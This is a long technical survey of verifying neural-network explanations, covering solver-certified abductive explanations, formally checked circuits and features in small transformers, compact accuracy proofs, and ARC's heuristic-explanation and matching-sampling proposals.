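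If the second input is also free, the merged network's ranges become 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. They overlap, which could mean that the prediction can change or only that merging made the ranges too wide. The program looks for a counterexample and runs it on the original network. If the original network's prediction doesn't change, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. Here, the less heavily merged network gives 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, so the second input can be left free.

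The average time per explanation fell from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from about six and a half hours to just under three hours on traffic signs. Anchor took about a second on CIFAR-10, but only 3% of its explanations guaranteed the prediction, even over changes as small as 0.001.

### Freeing many pixels at once

Testing pixels one at a time is slow, but freeing several together because each passed a separate test is unsound. For the loan applicant with a guarantor, freeing either her income or the guarantor alone is safe, but if both are freed, she can be refused.

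FAME, Boumazouza and colleagues' method, instead adds up upper limits on how much changing each pixel could help each rival class. Suppose two rival classes trail the predicted class by 10 and 20 points. Pixel A could help them by at most 2 and 8 points, pixel B by 7 and 4, and pixel C by 3 and 3. Freeing A and C together is safe because the rival classes would gain at most 5 and 11 points. Freeing B as well would raise the first total to 12, more than the 10-point gap, so B stays fixed. After freeing each batch of pixels, FAME recalculates the limits over a smaller domain, which often makes them tighter and lets it free more pixels.

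On one small network for handwritten digits, Boumazouza and colleagues combined FAME with VERIX+, the previous leading method. The average explanation shrank from 160 to 114 pixels and the time fell from 57 to 34 seconds. On one of their traffic-sign networks, the time fell from 56 to 9 seconds but the explanations grew from 313 to 333 pixels, although the researchers describe the improvement in size as consistent.

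They also tried a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. They report an average of only 241 for the full procedure, which is odd because its final stage can only free more pixels. The averages may cover different sets of images. By these figures, the explanation contains between about half and three quarters of the picture on average, and some of those pixels may be unnecessary because FAME's limits are conservative.

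### When the solver runs out of time

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) also addresses solver timeouts, which are common on large networks. When the solver times out, ordinary deletion keeps the pixel, just as it would if there were a counterexample, so a reader can't tell which pixels are necessary for the prediction and which ones the solver failed to settle. Before this work, researchers could prove that an explanation contained nothing superfluous only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs, the simple non-linear units common in neural networks.

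Their largest network has about 230,000 such units and 17 million adjustable numbers. For three CIFAR-10 images, ordinary deletion took about seven hours per image and kept 731 of 1,024 pixels on average. It didn't find a counterexample for any of the pixels it kept.

Their alternative sorts pixels into three groups: those the solver proved could be free, those with a counterexample, and those it left undecided. It also lets undecided pixels vary while it tests the rest, which makes counterexamples easier to find. With this definition, the average time fell to under two hours per image. FaVeX, the program they used to compute both kinds of explanation, also saves time by reusing work from earlier queries and starting each search for a counterexample near the result of the previous one. On much smaller networks, with 20 and 100 units, FaVeX computed ordinary explanations up to 13 and 16 times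 faster than earlier algorithms.

| Method | CIFAR-10 network | Largest change per free pixel | Pixels kept, of 1,024 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction and refinement | Two convolutional layers | 0.001 | 308 (with a limit of 1,000 s) | 1,181 s (without a limit) |
| FAME | Five convolutional layers | 0.008 | 548 after repeated rounds, 783 for the full procedure | 1,935 s for repeated rounds |
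| FaVeX | Seven layers, 230,000 units | 0.063 | 733, of which 266 undecided | 6,533 s |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the networks, domains and computers all differ. A larger permitted change makes the guarantee stronger but requires the program to keep more pixels.

De Palma and colleagues argue that the pixels with counterexamples are the informative part of an explanation. In support, they show a handwritten digit where these pixels suggest how it could become a different digit. This argument relies on how the picture looks, and their own worked example gives a reason for caution. In a small network with nine input features, ordinary deletion proved that the eighth feature could be free. Under the new definition, the same feature has a counterexample and is classed as decisive, because the undecided seventh feature was free to vary at the same time. A reader therefore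 needs to know which features were undecided before treating any other feature as decisive.

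## Claims about a network's inner workings that a solver can check

An abductive explanation identifies a few features that provably guarantee an output, but not how the network computes the output from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe those steps. They may claim that a circuit carries out a task, or that a unit in a replacement network represents a particular idea. They usually support these claims with examples and experiments. A solver can check some of these claims, but only after someone states them exactly.

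### How researchers usually argue for circuits and features

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks used in current language models. A transformer passes each word's activations through a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and an MLP block, which processes each word separately. A circuit is a set of these parts, or of single neurons inside them, along with their connections.

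To find a circuit, researchers often run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail that changes the answer. They copy the activations of one part from the second run into the first and record how much the output changes. The parts with the largest effects make up the circuit. Researchers then switch parts off, for instance by setting their activations to zero, and measure performance on the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives formulas for three tests of this kind:

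- necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit off) / (performance of the whole model)
- sufficiency = (performance with everything else off) / (performance of the whole model)
- specificity = (effect on this task of switching the circuit off) / (sum of its effects on this task and a set of others)

Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right, 18% with the circuit off, and 72% with everything else off. Necessity and sufficiency are then both 0.8, which looks like strong evidence that the circuit is responsible for the model's correct answers.

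A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, in five language models. For most tasks, switching off the task's own circuit hurt performance more than switching off a random set of parts of the same size and kind. But with circuits from one of the methods, switching off a different task's circuit hurt performance almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the model may need for almost everything.

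Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples of a task. The two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task overlapped less (an intersection over union of 0.23) than one method's circuits for two different tasks (0.56 on average).

The results also depend on how researchers switch off parts of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested several published circuits, including a well-known one in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Their faithfulness scores varied greatly with choices such as whether to switch off whole parts or single connections. Similarly, the results of tests that delete pixels from an image depend on the colour that replaces them.

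Many different explanations can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own, and an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each one as a set of logic gates. This matters to someone who claims to know how the model does the task, though Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. Networks that they trained on several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, so the problem may be less severe in large models, but nobody can list every circuit in a large model to find out.

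The usual evidence for a feature's label is a set of texts that strongly activate the feature. Another language model reads these texts and writes the label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a finding that such labels scored about as well for replacement networks fitted to random models as for those fitted to trained models. A label that fits its examples is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the idea in the label.

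Examples also cover only the inputs that someone tried. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had both labeled as detecting a repeated word. They let every number that represents the words change slightly and calculated an upper limit on each other word's attention score minus the top word's score. If all these limits are below zero, the head's top word cannot change within that range. With changes of up to 0.0005, one head passed on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one.

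Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that inspecting single inputs can reveal this difference, although the researchers say it can't. On the unaltered sentences, the first head behaved as labelled in all 60 cases and the second in only 36. Failing the check doesn't prove that a head would change its top word, since the calculated limit may be too cautious. The check still gives information that examples can't, because a pass covers infinitely many inputs.

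### Four properties of a circuit

Somani writes claims about circuits in a form that a solver can refute. Let D be the declared domain, a finite list of prompts. Let C be the circuit, and let d(C, x) be the candidate output (a single or double closing mark, in the quotation task) that it scores highest on prompt x. P is a short reference program that gives the intended answer. The four properties are:

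1. Agreement with the program: for every x in D, d(C, x) = P(x).
2. Necessity of each connection: for every connection e in C, there is some x in D where d(C, x) ≠ d(C∖e, x). Here C∖e is the circuit with the contribution of e set to zero.
3. Invariance to irrelevant changes: for all x and x′ in D, if R(x, x′) then d(C, x) = d(C, x′). R is a stated relation that holds when two prompts differ only in ways that shouldn't matter.
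4. Robustness: for every x in D and every η whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)). Here r(x) is the circuit's final list of numbers, and G is the step that turns this list into a choice.

To check agreement, the solver looks for a prompt in D on which the circuit and the program differ.

Robustness has a simple formula if the model scores each candidate t with a weighted sum of the final numbers, uₜ · r + bₜ. Let y be the chosen candidate and mₜ(x) its lead over candidate t. Changing every number by at most ε can reduce that lead by at most ε × Σᵢ |u_y,ᵢ − uₜ,ᵢ|. The certified radius, the size of change below which the choice can't switch, is therefore

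ρ(x) = the smallest value, over all t ≠ y, of mₜ(x) / Σᵢ |u_y,ᵢ − uₜ,ᵢ|

Suppose the final list has three numbers, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) for a double mark and (−1, 1, 0.5) for a single mark. The weights differ by 3, 2 and 0, which add up to 5. If the double mark leads by 0.1, the radius is 0.1/5 = 0.02.

Somani verified all four properties for a quotation circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six, in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. Each task had 128 possible inputs.

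Somani also used a solver to test a program proposed as a description of a quotation circuit that other researchers had found. The program matched the circuit on every example used to select it, but the solver found that the two differed on an input made up of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The circuit chose a single closing mark, while the program chose a double one, which is what most people would choose and what the circuit ought to have chosen.

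### Rebuilding a circuit to verify it

Somani then tried a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, planning at first to find circuits in the trained model and verify them. In each of three rounds, Somani selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them once on new ones. The bracket circuits were right on 247 of 256 new prompts in the first round and 255 of 256 in the second. In the third, a quotation circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512. The bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. These scores are excellent by the usual standards, but one wrong answer is enough to disprove a claim about every prompt.

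The calculations inside ordinary attention heads were also too complex for the solver at this size, so Somani changed the model:

1. Somani trained it with simpler versions of some of its mathematical functions, then removed the steps that rescale its activations. The removal barely affected how well it predicted text.
2. Short programs replaced the attention patterns of two heads in the quotation circuit. Each program chooses which words to read from by their identity and position.
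3. Somani froze the rest of the model and adjusted only the weights that carry information into and out of the two program heads.
4. A new search for the circuit, on the full set of prompts, found that one of the two heads was unnecessary.

The final circuit has three connections. They run from the word's initial numbers to the first MLP block, from that block to the remaining program head, and from that head to the output. The declared domain is 1,280 prompts, half of which need a single mark and half a double mark. All four properties hold on this domain. Deleting any one connection changes the choice on 640 prompts. The smallest certified radius is 0.01515, above the required 0.01. The whole check took 67 seconds.

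Comparing a circuit with a program on 1,280 prompts doesn't require a solver, as Somani acknowledges, because running them all is enough. The robustness result adds more, since it covers infinitely many changes to the final numbers. None of the results extends to other prompts, and Somani reports that the circuit fails on a short artificial input outside the domain. The proof also covers only the choice between two marks, so it doesn't show that the model would produce either one when it could choose any word.

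The more serious limit is that the proof is about a circuit that Somani partly wrote. The original model's attention heads may not follow the programs that replaced them. With both heads deleted, the original model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way to do the task. The rebuilt model got the same score with both program heads deleted. Each connection is necessary to the circuit when everything else is off, but the full rebuilt model nearly always chooses correctly without the program heads. It would therefore be misleading to say that even the rebuilt model closes quotation marks by running this program.

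In earlier attempts, training the whole model with the programs installed produced correct answers, but the model gave the same answers with both programs removed. Somani therefore froze the rest of the model. This guarantees that the adjustment can't create a new route around the programs, although it leaves the existing one in place.

The experiment is better evidence about how to build a verifiable model than about how an existing one works. If a developer releases the rebuilt model, the proof applies to the model people use, and that model predicts text only slightly worse than the original. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 24.67 to 25.57 when Somani added and adjusted the programs. The proof is much less useful to someone who needs to understand a model already in use, because it describes the rebuilt version. The method has also worked for only one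 narrow task at this scale. Somani has not yet built a verified circuit for closing brackets, which calls for the same kind of rule.

### Circuit discovery with guarantees

A search can instead include verification from the start, without changing the network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this for image networks, with three kinds of guarantee.

Input robustness means that the circuit stays close to the full network f over a continuous region Z, such as all small changes to a set of pictures:

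for every z in Z, ‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ

Here f_C is the circuit's output, α is a fixed set of values for the parts outside the circuit (zero, for example), and δ is the largest difference allowed.

Patching robustness deals with the choice of α, which is otherwise arbitrary. The picture x stays fixed, and the parts outside the circuit may take any values that they could have on some input in Z:

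for every such α, ‖f_C(x | rest = α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Hadad and colleagues check either property by joining the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. A standard verifier then checks that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

The third guarantee is minimality, which can mean several things. In their toy example, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts with these values:

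- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1, so two equal values cancel. The network combines all six parts with ⊕, and the result is always x₂. Circuits can be minimal in four ways, from weakest to strongest:

- Some part is essential. In {v₁, v₆}, removing v₁ breaks the circuit, but v₆ can go.
- Every part is essential when removed alone. This holds for {v₁, v₂, v₃}, even though removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm.
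- No group of parts can go. This holds for {v₂, v₄}, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.
- No working circuit is smaller. Only {v₁} qualifies.

A proof that a circuit has no superfluous parts doesn't show that it is the only such circuit. Five circuits in this network meet the third condition: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. They describe different calculations, since {v₁} copies x₂ and the pairs recover it by cancelling x₁.

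Removing parts from this network one at a time stops at {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. Only v₆ can be removed on its own, although v₁ alone would be enough. The search gets stuck because adding a part to a circuit can break it, as adding v₂ to {v₁} does. Abductive explanations don't have this problem, since fixing an extra feature can never break a guarantee. Hadad and colleagues prove that the problem disappears for circuits if the search requires both kinds of robustness and two further conditions hold. The region for patching must include the region for inputs, and any mixture of values that the parts can take must itself be possible.

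One study compared circuits from a verified search with circuits from an ordinary search, which tests agreement only on sampled pictures. The circuits consisted of single neurons for the handwritten digits and of filters, which detect local patterns, for the other datasets.

| Pictures | Ordinary circuits that were robust over the whole region | Average parts, ordinary | Average parts, verified | Average time, verified |
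|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits were robust in every case, which the search guarantees by removing a part only after the verifier has proved that the smaller circuit still agrees with the network. The more informative results are that most of the ordinary circuits failed and that the verified ones needed only one to three more parts on average. The ordinary searches took less than a second. Patching gave a similar result. When an ordinary search set the parts outside the circuit to zero or to their averages, 33% to 63% of its circuits held over the full range of possible values.

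*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that verified circuit discovery and proofs of a model's overall accuracy still work only on small models, and that neither identifies a unique true circuit.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search returns the same circuit after a limited number of changes to its set of examples. The method does this by leaving undecided any parts that it can't settle reliably. This addresses a weakness of circuit discovery, but a search could still return the same wrong circuit every time.

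### Features that change with a synonym

Researchers studying large language models often examine a replacement network instead of the model's own units, because those units tend to respond to many unrelated things. One kind, a sparse autoencoder, takes in the numbers that pass between two layers and is trained to reproduce them. Another, a transcoder, is trained to reproduce the output of an MLP block. Both have thousands of units, called features, only a few of which are active for any word. People read the labels of the active features as an account of what the model is doing.

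Ladner and Althoff tested whether these accounts survive small changes in wording. They replaced one word in each sentence taken from Wikipedia with a dictionary synonym. They then used intersection over union to measure the overlap between the 20 most active features for a later word before and after the change. An overlap of 1 means all 20 features stayed, and 0.37 means about 11 did.

| Model | Autoencoder, average over layers | Autoencoder, worst layer | Transcoder, average over layers | Transcoder, worst layer |
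|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.37 | not tested | not tested |

When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the averages fell to between 0.13 and 0.54. These are worst-case figures. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff drew a box around the activations that the reworded versions produced, then searched the box for the point where the top features changed most. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so an actual synonym may change the top features less than the table indicates.

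Stable features wouldn't prove much on their own. Ladner and Althoff imagine a replacement network that always shows the same harmless features, whatever the model does. Its overlap would be a perfect 1, and its account of the model would be worthless. They therefore also measure how far the replacement network can depart from the model. For a transcoder at one layer, the claim is that

for every point H in the box, no entry of MLP(H) − TC(H) is larger than δ in size

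where MLP(H) is the block's output and TC(H) is the transcoder's. For an autoencoder, the comparison is between H and its reconstruction. To find the smallest δ they can prove, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the block and the transcoder side by side on the same box, and subtract one output from the other.
2. Calculate a set that is certain to contain every possible difference.
3. If the whole set lies between −δ and δ, the claim is proved, so try half of δ. If not, try double.
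4. Once one value has passed and a smaller one has failed, keep narrowing the range between them.

A separate search for bad points gives a lower limit on the true gap. In GPT-2, both the proved bound and this lower limit rose in later layers, so the growing gap isn't just a result of cautious calculation.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 with an added penalty on the size of the set of possible differences. The bound they could prove became about 90% tighter, and the average number of active features on an unaltered sentence fell from 74 to 14. But the median bound was still about 50, while the numbers in a typical box varied by only about 0.7 in either direction. The proof still allows errors much larger than the changes the rewording caused.

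The same method can show which features must stay in the top 20 by calculating the highest and lowest value that each feature can take in the box. A feature is guaranteed to stay if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original 20 passed this test, though the others might stay too.

Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word on 21% of the versions with one synonym. When the model's calculation changes, an accurate replacement network should show different features, so a low overlap is correct. Ladner and Althoff attribute the small number of guaranteed features to the model for this reason. That is plausible, but with a median bound of about 50, the replacement network could also be a cause.

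The proofs also apply to only one layer at a time. The researchers built each box from activations they recorded, rather than by calculating how every rewording passes through the earlier layers. Joining the layers into one proof would require each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the next layer's box, but at layer 6 the box is about five times too small.

A tight bound wouldn't confirm the labels that people attach to the numbers either, because it limits only numerical errors. Ladner and Althoff add that an accurate replacement network may have no feature for something unsafe that the model represents. To check a label, someone would have to state which inputs it covers, then test whether the feature is active on those inputs and inactive on others.

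## Explanations that no human needs to understand

People label features so that other people can understand them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping AI systems in line with human intent, does not require explanations to be understandable to people. It defines an explanation of a neural network as whatever information lets an algorithm predict the network's behaviour. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC accepts that such an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. The solver-checked circuits still came with short programs that people could follow. ARC reached its position partly through work it funded on proofs about a very small network similar to a language model.

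### Proving that a small transformer is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers from different random starting points to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP blocks. The transformers' average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92%.

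Gross and colleagues wanted to prove statements of the form "this model's accuracy is at least b". Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program never outputs a number above the model's true accuracy, whatever weights it is given. The second is a record of running that program on one model's weights, and the output is b. The record is far longer than the argument, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

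The most obvious program finds the exact accuracy by trying every input, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. To find proofs between these extremes, the researchers worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to into the output.

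They used this knowledge to shorten their proofs. For example, they proved that a model of this kind must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers. Checking only those simpler sequences takes about four million times fewer operations. Even shorter proofs assume the worst case for parts of the calculation instead of computing them.

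| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Assume the worst about some parts | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |

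The averaging trick shows how understanding a model can improve a proof. Suppose the right answer's lead over a rival is A + B, and both amounts depend on the largest number in the sequence. For one largest number, A is 10 and B is between −1 and 1. For another, A is 0 and B is between 9 and 11. The lead is never below 9, but a program that saves time by finding the worst A and the worst B separately gets 0 − 1 = −1, which is too low to prove that the right answer wins. If the program first moves B's average for each largest number (0 or 10) into A, then A is 10 in both cases, what remains of B is at least −1, and the program proves a lead of at least 9. The trick works because, as the researchers knew from studying the models, B depends on little besides the largest number.

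Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding. They measure understanding by "unexplained dimensions", the number of free parameters someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct. The table's evidence for this conclusion is mainly the large gaps between its first three rows. The pattern is weak among the shortest proofs, and the last one leaves fewer dimensions unexplained but takes about twice as many operations.

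A second, more persuasive result concerns the proofs that treat the attention calculation as a single pattern in which larger numbers get more weight. The closer a model was to that pattern, the higher the accuracy those proofs could guarantee, even among proofs of the same length. The guaranteed accuracy therefore tests how faithful the interpretation is. The short proofs that rely on the explanation "it attends to the largest number and copies it" guarantee about 70% accuracy at best, although that explanation of these models sounds complete.

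### Why proof may be too strict

A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have no effect in practice. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified several matrices in the attention calculation, each time introducing a small error. The errors mostly didn't accumulate, but the researchers had no short argument for why, so they had to assume the worst combination in their proof. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless. The problem is likely to get worse with every extra layer.

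ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents this as one example of why it is very hard to prove a lack of structure. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because nothing seems to favour any digit, but they have no proof. ARC thinks guarantees for large networks would need many proofs of this sort and doesn't expect anyone to find them.

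The alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives a best guess by assuming that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. For π, the guess is one tenth, and it changes if someone finds a pattern in the digits. Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. When they find that one curve-detecting neuron activates another, they assume that no third neuron cancels the effect, although they haven't checked every neuron.

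ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the models that find the largest number. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did, which is good evidence that worst-case reasoning was the obstacle. But unlike a proved bound of 70%, a heuristic estimate can be wrong. For example, the explanation might overlook a neuron that cancels an effect only on rare inputs, and that neuron could be exactly what a safety check needs to find. ARC hopes that a thorough search for structure can make up for the missing guarantee.

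### Counting surprise

To compare heuristic explanations, ARC counts how much surprise they leave, in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a fair coin landing heads is worth one bit. The rule is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the facts in the explanation that could easily have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

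ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. ARC explains this in four stages:

1. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
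2. The final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this fact costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits. The total is about 107.25.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, which cost 15 more bits. Counterparts therefore tend to take opposite values. Their correlation is −1 in the first layer and halves at each later layer, because nobody has yet noticed any pattern in the AND and OR gates. At the final gate it is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. That leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits, for a total of about 107.17.
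4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and the other way round. The 7 pairs cost 7 more bits. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR gate must output TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

Only the last stage is a proof. The third stage uses 15 bits and saves barely more than that, so its value becomes clear only in the fourth. An automated search for explanations would have to continue through steps like this, which bring almost no immediate gain.

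ARC can be confident that 23 bits is about the minimum, because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then negating a copy. For trained networks, ARC proposes that a person or program fully understands the network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. Nobody can count those bits exactly. The method replaces intuitive judgment with a calculation, but the total still depends on which alternatives someone chooses to count. For example, the OR gate adds only one bit because ARC treats AND as the one other option.

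### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on random inputs and average the results. This works badly for rare events. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, so sampling would need about that many runs to find one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

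ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that knowing a network's structure is always at least as useful as sampling. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation roughly as large as itself or smaller, and an algorithm given that explanation can estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling could in the same time.

That version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the average output, and the algorithm could copy it. ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asking for the average over x when c is chosen at random. In a lending model, c might be an applicant's record and x the economic conditions over the next year. An explanation that contained only the overall approval rate would be of little use for a randomly chosen applicant. A 40-bit record would have about a trillion possible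 values, too many for the explanation to list an answer for each.

In the formal version, M is a type of network, θ its adjustable numbers, π the explanation and G the estimating algorithm. For every M there is a G such that, for every θ, there is a π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|) that meets three conditions for every ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
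3. G is mechanistic.

|π| and |θ| are the sizes of π and θ, and O(…) means "at most a constant times". The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N. Setting N = 1/ε² gives the error limit in the second condition, and the first condition allows about as much time as N runs. If ε is 0.01, for example, the algorithm must match the accuracy of an average of 10,000 samples.

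ARC asks only that the algorithm match sampling, because some behaviour has no explanation. Suppose a network's output depends on just ten input bits and happens to be 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations. The explanation can identify the ten bits, but the 49% is an accident, so the algorithm has to run the combinations to find it. If it had time to run only 512 of them, it would do slightly better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

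The principle guarantees only that an explanation exists, which is little help if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, in which another algorithm follows the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, taking about as long as the training itself. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

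ARC doesn't require the algorithm to verify the explanation's claims. An explanation might include the claim that training happened to pick an unusually unlucky network, and the algorithm would have to use that claim without checking it. People can check the estimate by comparing it with sampled results, but that is impossible for an event that happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, the kind of event for which ARC most wants to use the method. Confidence in those estimates has to come from theorems about the algorithm and from its record on events common enough to sample.

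### What "mechanistic" means

The third condition uses a word that ARC has not formally defined. This is a serious gap, because ordinary sampling meets the other two conditions with no explanation, so the principle would be trivially true without the third.

ARC describes a mechanistic estimate of a network's average output as one deduced from the network's structure. In its example, an explanation suggests an average of 0, but an algorithm then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because it has no structural basis for assuming that the other inputs behave like those 100. If the network does output 1 on every input, the algorithm needs an explanation of why before it can give the right answer.

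A rule of thumb in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Michael Winer, is never to assume that unseen behaviour looks like seen behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network, each of its parts, and anything calculated from them. Winer illustrates it by giving each whole number up to 2³⁰ a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and their scores add up to −40. Sampling gives an estimated average of −40/1,000, or −0.04. A mechanistic estimate is based on the assumption that the unchecked scores cancel out, so it is −40/2³⁰, or almost exactly zero. The person may choose the 1,000 numbers at random, because the rule restricts only what they infer from them.

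Winer admits that readers won't get a complete idea of the concept. The examples make the distinction clear in simple cases, and ARC says its researchers agree well enough about what counts to guide their work. But two people could still disagree about whether a complicated algorithm qualifies, and the principle gives them no way to settle it. One way around this is to ask for estimates that clearly beat plain random sampling, which anyone can measure. This test isn't conclusive either, because a cleverer way of choosing samples might also pass it.

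### Three small networks

ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand neural networks fully. ARC treats an explanation of a trained model as "a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss", where loss is the error that training reduces. In practice, ARC estimates accuracy instead. The best-studied networks in *AlgZoo* read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

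| Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 error in about 13,000 | Understood |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not understood |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller. The smallest network calculates a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ and chooses a position by the sign of the result. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but they take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four regions, their relative sizes guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only in a thin sliver next to the line x₀ = x₁. The sliver takes up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 part in 13,000, very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

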